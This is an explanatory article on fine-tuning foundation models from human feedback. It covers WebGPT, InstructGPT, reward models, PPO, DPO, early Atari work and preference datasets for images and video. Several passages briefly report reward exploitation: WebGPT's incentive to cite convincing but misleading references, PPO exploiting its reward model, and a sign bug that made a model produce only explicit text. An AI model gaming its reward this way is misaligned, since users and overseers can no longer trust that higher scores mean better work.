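# Fine-tuning foundation models from human feedback outside natural language

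## How WebGPT and InstructGPT trained language models on human feedback

Fine-tuning from human feedback adapts a large machine-learning model by training it further on people's judgments of its outputs. The model is usually a foundation model, which its developers first train on broad data (pretraining) and then adapt to particular tasks. Fine-tuning is the second, smaller round of training. People guide it by producing an example of a good output or by choosing the better of two outputs. The approach suits tasks that are hard to write down as a rule but easy to judge, such as giving a helpful answer or making an attractive picture, where most people can tell a better attempt from a worse one.

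Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried training models on human feedback in 2017, using Atari games and simulated robots. The method became famous through its use on text, where later work followed the approach of two OpenAI papers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a family of models, InstructGPT, to carry out written instructions of almost any kind. Both started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

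### From demonstrations to a reward model

Given some text, a pretrained language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. For example, when Ouyang and colleagues prompted GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time, it returned three more story prompts. These would be a plausible continuation of a web page of writing exercises, but they don't provide the story the prompt asked for.

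The first remedy is to train the model on demonstrations, which are examples people produce of the desired output or behaviour. Developers collect thousands of them and train the model to give the demonstrator's tokens a high probability. Only the training data changes. When the demonstrations record actions rather than prose, this is usually called behavioural cloning. Imitation rewards the model for resembling the demonstrator, not for quality as such, so Nakano and colleagues thought it unlikely to lead far beyond human performance.

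People can judge quality directly by comparing two outputs for the same prompt and picking the better one. But reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scored well, needs a score for every attempt. Each InstructGPT run used 256,000 attempts, too many for people to read. So the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would have chosen, and use it to score the attempts. Both OpenAI teams built their reward model from a language model that they had already fine-tuned. They removed the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead.

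People give verdicts, though, and the reward model gives numbers. The link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. Each contestant has a score, and the chance that one beats the other depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of outputs A and B, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the formula predicts that a person will prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of two points gives 88%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference. Since the zero point is arbitrary, the InstructGPT team shifted its scale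 so that the human demonstrations had an average score of zero.

Training the reward model runs the formula backwards. For a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The gradient on the scores is also about 2.7 times as large for B, the less expected choice. Disagreement between labellers does little harm with this loss. If they split 73 to 27 over a certain kind of pair, the best-fitting score gap for those pairs is one point.

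### Optimising against the reward

Once they have a reward model, the developers use it to train the language model, which they now treat as a policy, meaning a rule that chooses outputs. They can't simply maximise the reward, because the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons between fairly ordinary outputs, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from those. Past some point, the score keeps rising but people no longer agree that the outputs are better, which researchers call over-optimisation.

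The standard guard is a KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The developers keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference model, and charge the policy for departing from it. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces output $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and outputs, and $\beta$ sets the price. Both teams used a $\beta$ of 0.02. At that price, an output that the policy has made 22,000 times likelier than it was under the reference model (a logarithm of 10) loses 0.2 points of reward. That sounds like a very long leash, but the setting matters: Ouyang and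 colleagues got poor ratings from people both with no penalty and with a $\beta$ of 2, and the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02.

Both teams pursued this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the policy generates a batch of outputs (512 in InstructGPT's case) and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect at each point in an output. The update makes the chosen tokens more likely if the result beat this estimate and less likely if it fell short. "Proximal" refers to a limit on the size of the update. Once a token's probability has changed by about 20% since the start of the round, there is no further gain from moving it in the same direction, which prevents one lucky batch from changing the policy too much. The drawback is that a training run has to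 handle four large networks: the policy, a reference model, the reward model and the value function.

Best-of-n sampling, which Nakano and colleagues also call rejection sampling, requires no further training of the policy and almost no tuning. For each prompt, the policy generates n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This takes more compute at inference, since best-of-64 generates 64 answers to deliver one. The method can only select outputs that the policy already produces occasionally, which limits the improvement. This also tends to limit over-optimisation, though with a large enough n the method will still select outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

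Direct preference optimisation (DPO) arrived in 2023, after both papers, and does without the reward model. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, begins from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best possible policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the equation can also give the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Putting that into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the awkward term vanish, since both outputs answer the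 same prompt and share the same $Z(x)$. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the parameters under training. Each comparison widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected output, measured against the reference model, and the procedure is ordinary supervised learning. DPO is appealing partly because it needs no separate reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a reliable reward model is hard to train and a bad one can spoil the policy. In the experiments of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the method matched or beat PPO-based training with almost no tuning, though the paper left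 open whether over-optimisation returns in another form. A drawback of basic DPO is that the policy learns from a fixed set of pairs and gets no score on the new outputs it produces as it changes.

### WebGPT: feedback on answers found by browsing

Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser. At each step the model received a written summary that included the question, the visible part of the page and its past actions, and it replied with a single command. It could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a numbered link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. Any other text used up a move and had no effect. Each step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only record of earlier steps. Quoting a passage saved it as a reference with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and its saved quotes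 and wrote an answer that cited them.

A pretrained model does not know the format of these commands, so it needed demonstrations first. Contractors produced 6,209 demonstrations by answering questions in a graphical version of the same browser. They also made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of model answers. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, or about 5,100 hours of paid work in total. Fifty-six contractors took part, and the five most productive supplied about half the data.

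The quotes made it feasible to judge the answers. Checking an arbitrary factual claim can take expertise, so the team asked contractors only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim in the answer. The contractors then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale, which the team reduced to better, worse or equal for training. Two contractors agreed 73% of the time. The paper acknowledges that judging answers this way gives the model an incentive to pick references that contractors will find convincing, even where those references misrepresent the balance of evidence.

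The team trained models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters by behavioural cloning, then compared two ways of using the reward model. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest cloned model to a single answer from it 68% of the time, and preferred answers from the version trained with PPO 58% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-64 gave little improvement over best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why PPO helped less. A page's contents are hard to predict before the model opens it, and 64 attempts let the model visit many more sites, with the best answer chosen in hindsight. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from cloned and best-of-n models, which may have made it easier for PPO to exploit. Careful tuning of the cloned baseline removed much of the advantage that PPO had first appeared to have.

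The final WebGPT system, the 175-billion-parameter model with best-of-64, beat the human demonstrators' answers in 56% of comparisons. It beat the highest-voted Reddit answers in 69%, with citations stripped out and new contractors judging from brief instructions. The first figure is more informative because the demonstrators had worked to the same criteria as the judges, whereas Reddit users were often writing quick, friendly explanations and had not agreed to be judged by those criteria. A model that only imitated its demonstrators should win about 50% of comparisons against them, so 56% suggests that learning from human comparisons helped. The margin is modest, however, and the WebGPT paper notes that imitation alone might exceed 50% by being less erratic than the people it copies. The comparison was also uneven because the system selected its answer from 64 attempts, while the demonstrators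 made one.

WebGPT could take up to 100 browsing actions before it began writing its answer. People judged only the answer and its references, and the reward model scored the same things once, at the end of the episode (one complete attempt at the task). Neither judgment took account of searches that led nowhere. The KL penalty applied at every token, but nobody marked which actions had helped. The team found that the writing phase explained slightly more of the variation in reward than the browsing phase did, despite taking far fewer steps. They therefore followed each full episode with 15 more in which the model only rewrote the answer from the same quotes, which roughly doubled how much it learned from a given amount of experience. Judging only the end result was workable because it was a short text with its evidence attached.

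### InstructGPT: feedback on instructions of every kind

InstructGPT did not use a browser and covered a broader range of tasks than WebGPT. Most of its prompts came from customers who had tried earlier OpenAI models through a web interface. Almost half were requests for a piece of writing, and the rest included questions, brainstorming, chat, rewriting and summaries. Over 96% were in English. About 40 contractors produced the demonstrations and judgments. They had first taken a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers.

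Training went through three stages:

1. Contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 further customer prompts, with no human labels at all, while PPO raised its score under the reward model.

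Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since one ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs. But when the team shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its examples instead of learning the general pattern) within a single pass, because each output appeared in many pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed the problem and saved computation. The reward model had only 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because training it at the larger size could be unstable. The third stage was simpler than WebGPT's equivalent, since each episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one reward.

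InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about as often as WebGPT's. To test whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unseen group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for contractors in the training groups. Since 69.6% is close to the rate at which contractors agreed with each other, much of the remaining error may come from human disagreement. Contractors who had contributed no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. However, all the contractors came through the same two suppliers, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to a specific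 group of people, not to human values in general.

The best-known finding is that labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The comparison somewhat favours InstructGPT, because most of the test prompts came from people who were already writing for an instruction-following model. However, the results were much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, the rate of invented information was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT.

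Fine-tuning InstructGPT took far less computation than pretraining GPT-3, which had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day). Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning stage took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining computation. This comparison doesn't count the contractors' time.

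After PPO, however, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, a loss the researchers call an alignment tax. To limit it, they mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for still predicting such text well. The name InstructGPT refers to the models trained with this mixture. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter versions, with no examples in the prompt; higher is better.

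| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension, F1) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic, F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning, % correct) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The mixture recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, more than all of it on HellaSwag and very little on DROP. Part of the loss may reflect answer format rather than ability, because InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within two points of it on DROP when the prompt included a few worked examples. The team also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even with $\beta$ at a hundred times its usual value, the benchmark scores did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. So staying close to the reference model on customer prompts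 does not by itself preserve the model's abilities on other kinds of text.

InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why one should eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It hedged on simple questions, which the researchers suspect happened because they had told labellers to reward humility. In most cases it did as the user asked even when that could cause harm. For example, when the prompt called for maximally biased text, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

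### What the two papers left untested

Preference training is now one part of a longer process, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it. The process also includes instruction tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while training on verifiable problems improves performance in domains such as mathematics.

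WebGPT and InstructGPT showed that tens of thousands of judgments from a few dozen people can improve a large pretrained model more than a hundredfold increase in size does, as judged by those people and others like them. Both worked only with text. WebGPT's clicks and scrolls were typed commands, and its browser replaced every picture on a page with a written description or a bare label. Working with text also simplified the method. One kind of network could serve as policy, reward model and value function, and the probability of an output, which the KL penalty and later DPO need, was the product of token probabilities that the model already computes. Neither team tried a policy that produces pixels or motor commands, or asked people to judge a long stretch of behaviour that leaves no written answer at the end.

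## Why the method was applied to language models first

In March 2023, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues wrote in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that researchers had applied few forms of human feedback to foundation models outside natural language. They were looking back on a competition to fine-tune Minecraft agents, and they cited WebGPT and InstructGPT as the work on language models.

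The claim that language models came first covers foundation models, not all learning agents. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reviews several ways of training agents on human guidance, including preferences between stretches of behaviour. Pretraining an agent before training it on feedback was not new either. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues did this in 2018, but they pretrained the agent on human demonstrations of the game it was about to play, not on broad data, before it learned from preferences.

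The gap was also starting to close when Milani and colleagues wrote, because Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image model on human feedback the same year. Milani and colleagues believed that their competition was the first to test such fine-tuning on sequential decision-making, where an agent takes many actions in a row. WebGPT complicates that claim because it browsed in many steps before answering, though the claim holds up better for agents that act outside text.

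### From Atari games to text

The gap is surprising because the method started with games and simulated robots. In the late 2000s, a system called TAMER learned to predict the scores a person gave an agent's actions, and Lambert counts it among the first approaches to resemble the modern one. Early systems like this handled small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks and much harder tasks.

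In their experiments, a person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. This took three to five seconds on average. A reward model learned from the choices while the agent kept practising against its latest version. The first clips came from an untrained agent acting at random. The reward model scored every moment of behaviour, so the team applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of the scores over each clip:

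$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(o_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_t r(o_t^B, a_t^B)\Big)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observed at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it took. Because people make careless mistakes even on easy pairs, the team also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random.

To measure success, Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had a score and hid that score from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. (One of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the eight, and each result with human feedback comes from a single run.)

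The team used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, with mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat the one trained on the real score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards doing so. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious scoring rule, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to give.

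"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing. It also found that the feedback had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

In 2017 the method needed little human feedback and worked fairly well outside language. Two years later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave three reasons for moving it to text. They argued that people will probably need natural language to give AI systems complex goals, especially goals that involve values. They also wanted to prepare for proposed safety techniques in which people and models discuss the model's work. Finally, they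 saw an opportunity in pretrained language models, which had recently become much better, though they did not claim that text was the easiest place to start.

The researchers fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Labellers saw four continuations of a passage from a book and picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 such choices per task, labellers preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Summarising took 60,000 choices and went less well. The tuned model mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. The researchers suspected that labellers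 were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, addressed the problem mainly by improving the data. They collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries in large batches, trained their labellers closely and kept checking that the labellers agreed with the researchers. A 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned with this data wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries explain part of this, since controlling for length lowered the tuned models' scores by about five percentage points.

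Ouyang and colleagues then followed the same procedure for InstructGPT. Paul Christiano is an author of all four papers, from Atari to InstructGPT. The method probably reached language models early partly because the few people who knew it best moved into that field, though none of the papers gives this as a reason. Stiennon and colleagues expected it to work beyond language, on any task where people can compare samples, such as speech synthesis and music.

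### Five conditions that text met

The method was probably applied to language models first because text met five conditions that other domains met only in part. The pretrained model could already do the task some of the time, each attempt used few resources and did no harm, people could judge an output quickly, the model gave an exact probability for each output, and one prompt led to one judged output. Researchers discussed several of these conditions separately, but combining them to explain why language came first is an inference.

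Some initial ability matters because reinforcement learning strengthens what the policy already does. If a model succeeds on one attempt in 20, a batch of 64 attempts contains at least one success 96% of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000, only 0.6% of batches contain a success, and people will mostly be comparing failures. GPT-2 was good enough to start from. Ziegler and colleagues judged 6 of the 30 Reddit summaries it wrote before any tuning to be accurate. Nakano and colleagues called pretrained models crucial to WebGPT because reading comprehension and the ability to compose an answer came from pretraining. More generally, Lambert says that effective training on preferences needs a strong starting model.

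Christiano and colleagues trained agents without a pretrained model, but the agents could practice at length in simulators, and the researchers asked people to reward small signs of progress. Minecraft had no pretrained agent that could move around and explore until 2022. Robotics had no general pretrained model comparable to GPT-3 at that point.

Training uses a great many attempts, so they must be easy to produce. Ziegler and colleagues used two million for each model. Failed attempts must also be harmless, and one of the team's mistakes shows how little harm bad text does during training. A bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The researchers had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and only found out when the run had finished, but they lost nothing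 except the run. A robot arm training overnight with a reversed reward could break itself or injure someone.

A physical robot is also slow. At ten seconds per attempt, two million attempts would take one robot 231 days without a break. Christiano and colleagues noted that an agent's practice is often far easier to obtain than human attention, but their agents practised in simulators. Stiennon and colleagues described a summarising model's mistakes as fairly low-risk and easy to spot, but they meant this as a warning about more capable systems, not as their reason for choosing text.

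The reward model needs thousands of human judgments, so each one has to be quick. The summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments were shorter than 48 tokens, and a reader can skim a text that short or reread a doubtful phrase. Video is harder to skim, and Christiano and colleagues found that judging time grew in proportion to clip length, except for very short clips. An attempt to build a house in Minecraft can last 12 minutes, so watching two at normal speed takes 24 minutes, and 60,000 such comparisons would take 24,000 hours.

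Text does not always meet this condition either. WebGPT's comparisons took 10 minutes each, and quick judgments can be poor, as the copied summaries showed. But still images are at least as quick to judge as text, so this condition cannot explain why image generators came later.

The need for an exact probability comes from the mathematics of the update. Reinforcement learning has to work out how changing the model's parameters would change its average reward. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the basic result is

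$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the parameters change. In other words, each sampled output becomes more likely in proportion to its score. This requires the probability of the output, which a language model gives directly. If the four tokens of a short answer had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the answer had a probability of 0.036. The KL penalty uses the same figure, and without that penalty Ziegler and colleagues' model earned its reward with strings of disconnected words.

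The exact probability of an output is harder to calculate for a diffusion image generator than for a language model. The generator turns random noise into an image over many small steps, and the probability depends on all the paths that could end in that image. Developers therefore could not simply copy the language method, but they could still use human feedback in other ways, such as best-of-n sampling, which needs only a reward model. Game agents do not have this problem, since a typical policy gives a probability for each action. None of the OpenAI papers mentions exact probabilities as a reason for choosing text, so the idea that they influenced the order of events is also an inference.

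The last condition is that little happens between the prompt and the judgment. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a bandit environment, in which each choice gets its reward immediately and the episode ends. InstructGPT's responses were many tokens long, but nothing outside the model intervened while it wrote them, and the person judging saw the full text.

An agent in a game or a robot in a kitchen takes a series of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. One early mistake can ruin an otherwise competent attempt, and a rating of the whole attempt does not identify the mistake. This is known as the credit assignment problem. Christiano and colleagues reduced it by asking people to judge clips of a second or two, which works when quality is visible in a clip that short, as it is for a running gait but not for a plan for a house. WebGPT was an intermediate case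 that took many actions before producing a single answer to be judged. The problem is easier for image generators, because one prompt leads to one finished picture.

### Did commercial demand decide the order?

Companies also had a business reason to work on text, since language products brought in prompts, users and money. Ouyang and colleagues gave part of this reason when they wrote that correcting unwanted behaviour was especially important for models already used in hundreds of applications.

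Customers helped with the training too. Few people sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so the team first had labellers write some, partly based on the uses customers had described when joining the waiting list. After early instruction-following models went online, customers supplied real instructions, which made a large difference. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. This is partly because public datasets are weighted towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

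Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to passages from books, news articles and Reddit posts in 2019, before OpenAI sold access to a language model, so the dates don't fit a commercial explanation. The 2020 summarising work by Stiennon and colleagues and WebGPT also relied mainly on public data. Low cost doesn't explain the choice of text either. An Atari run cost about $61, whereas Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of labellers' time, and reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days).

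Commerce better explains how fast the method spread afterwards than why it was applied to language models first. According to Lambert, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made the method widely known. He adds that many companies still doubted they needed it, and that open research groups could not afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on data. A company with a popular chat product had the money and a steady supply of prompts.

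Image generators provide a rough test of the two explanations, because services such as Midjourney and DALL-E 2 also had paying users in 2022. If demand alone had set the order, feedback training should have reached image generators at about the same time as text, but the first work on them came about a year after InstructGPT. They met every condition except having an exact probability for each output. Robots lacked both a mass market and several of the conditions, so they don't help distinguish between the two explanations.

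## How people judge images, video and behaviour

A reward model can learn only what its raters could see and what the question allowed them to express. Neither limit was severe for InstructGPT's written responses. People can also view images quickly, but videos take time to watch, and a recording of a robot may not show what raters need to see.

### Pictures: who judges, and what they know

In 2023 three teams published large sets of comparisons between pictures made by text-to-image generators. They differed mainly in their choice of raters.

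For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) had people judge pictures generated from their own prompts. In their web app, a user typed a prompt, received two pictures and either chose one or declared a tie. The app replaced the rejected picture with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. The team found users through social media, required a Gmail or Discord login and banned anyone who judged implausibly fast. In a pilot, they tried showing four pictures at once, and two pictures without the tie option. Two pictures with ties gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. The dataset kept growing after the first release, and the second version has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

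For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators through a professional labelling company and trained them. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts by real users. The annotators rated each picture for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked four to nine pictures from best to worst. Written guidelines explained how to weigh these qualities when they conflicted. Inspectors checked every annotation, and the work took two months.

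Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) employed 57 contractors with no special training in art for HPDv2 (Human Preference Dataset v2), described in *Human Preference Score v2*. They also had ChatGPT rewrite many of the prompts as plain sentences. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB named one artist, Greg Rutkowski, and some asked for contradictory styles, which makes it hard to judge whether a picture matches the prompt.

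In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) extended this collection into HPDv3 by adding images from newer generators, high-quality photographs, and choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had made on Discord. They collected 9 to 19 judgments for each pair that did not come from Midjourney. To become annotators, applicants had to match the answers of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

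The comparisons in these four datasets record which picture the rater preferred but not why. A rater might reject a portrait for its six-fingered hand or for its dull lighting, and the label would be the same. ImageReward's separate ratings partly explain the choice, but they don't show which part of the picture is at fault. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) therefore collected more detailed feedback on about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which they describe about 90% of the pictures as flawed. Raters clicked on the places where a picture looked implausible or contradicted the prompt, with each click marking a small disc. They also clicked on any words in the prompt that the picture didn't match, and scored the picture from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. If the prompt asked for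 a yellow cat and the picture showed a black one, the rater would click on the cat and on the word "yellow".

The result, RichHF-18K, puts into practice an idea that a researcher on the 2017 Atari work had mentioned in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017): letting people point at parts of the screen. Raters could not click on an object that was missing from a picture, so the instructions told them to mark only the word for it. They also marked faces and hands more often than necessary, partly because people naturally look there first.

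| Dataset | Collected by | Size | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (first version) | Kirstain and colleagues | 583,747 training comparisons | 4,375 users of the app | Outside raters matched the user 68.0% of the time (chance: 56.8%) |
| ImageReward | Xu and colleagues | 136,892 comparisons | Trained annotators | 65.3% between annotators |
| HPDv2 | Wu and colleagues | 798,090 comparisons, 433,760 images | 57 contractors | About 62% to 93%, depending on the generators |
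| HPDv3 | Ma and colleagues | 1.17 million comparisons, 1.08 million images | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | 76.5% on average |
| RichHF-18K | Liang and colleagues | About 18,000 images with marks and scores | 27 trained annotators, three per image | Scores within one point for about 85% of images |

These agreement rates are hard to compare. The Pick-a-Pic figure counts half a point when only one of the two people, the user or the outside rater, declared a tie, which is why chance is above 50%. The outside raters were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they did only moderately better than chance. Kirstain and colleagues suggest this is because a user has a picture in mind and describes it incompletely, while an outsider sees only the description. Asking the user solves this but gives researchers less control. Wu and colleagues point out that 34.9% of the Pick-a-Pic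 examples come from prompts that appear more than 50 times.

Agreement also depends on how different the pictures are. In HPDv2, raters agreed 93% of the time when comparing pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with those from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 62% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2, which were closer in quality. A dataset can therefore have a high agreement rate because it contains easy pairs. Ma and colleagues report 76.5% agreement for HPDv3, compared with 59.9% for HPDv2, and credit better annotation. Some of the difference may come from HPDv3's wider range of quality, which extends to professional-looking photographs. The 59.9% is also lower than the rate for any pair of generators in Wu and colleagues' breakdown of HPDv2, so the two teams almost certainly calculated agreement differently.

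### Video: separate questions about appearance and motion

A video can look good in every frame and still fail because a cup slides uphill or a face changes between frames. A single verdict would mix such faults with everything else. For this reason Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, collected three verdicts on each pair of clips. They ran 16,000 prompts through 12 generators, which gave them 108,000 clips of three to six seconds, and formed 182,000 pairs. For each pair, professional annotators answered "A wins", "B wins" or "tie" on three dimensions:

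- Visual quality covers what a still frame would show, such as sharpness, detail and plausible anatomy.
- Motion quality covers stability from frame to frame, obedience to physical laws and whether enough moves at all.
- Text alignment covers the match to the prompt, including the subject, the action, the setting and any camera movement it asks for.

The guidelines had to cover the amount of movement because a nearly frozen clip avoids most motion errors. Three people judged each pair, and a reviewer decided when they disagreed. This produces a clean label that doesn't show whether the raters were divided.

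The same annotators also scored every clip from 1 to 5, so the team could directly test comparisons against scores. Reward models trained on the comparisons predicted people's choices better than those trained on the scores at every dataset size the team tried. Annotators could often still pick the better of two clips they had given the same score.

Judgments of video also go out of date. Most earlier datasets contained low-resolution clips of one to three seconds. Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on them would give too much weight to glitches that newer generators rarely produce, and too little to fine detail and longer movements.

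Other teams have kept the separate dimensions but changed the question. According to *Seedance 1.0* (2025), the technical report on a ByteDance video generator, labellers chose the best and worst videos on one named dimension, but only where the best was not inferior on the others. This keeps the reward model from learning to accept distorted bodies in exchange for livelier motion, but the data contain no evidence of how people would settle such a conflict. In *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026), the evaluators considered the same three aspects as Liu and colleagues but gave one overall answer: good, same or bad. The "same" option let them avoid guessing when two clips were nearly equal.

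### Four kinds of feedback on behaviour

People judge an agent or a robot on how it behaves over time. They can compare short clips, grade a whole attempt, compare attempts on a criterion they have named, or take over the controls.

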